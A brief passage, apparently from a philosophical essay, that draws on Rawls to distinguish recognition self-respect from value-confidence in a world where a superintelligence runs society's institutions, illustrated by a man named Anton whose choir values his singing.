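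Crego compares the difference between recognition self-respect and value-confidence to Rawls's distinction between the role of a society's basic institutions and the role of communities of people with shared interests. A superintelligence that ran the institutions could support recognition self-respect by securing everyone's rights, but it couldn't so easily supply the company of people who care about the same things. Anton might find that company in his choir, which wants him to sing on Thursday even though a machine could sing his part better.
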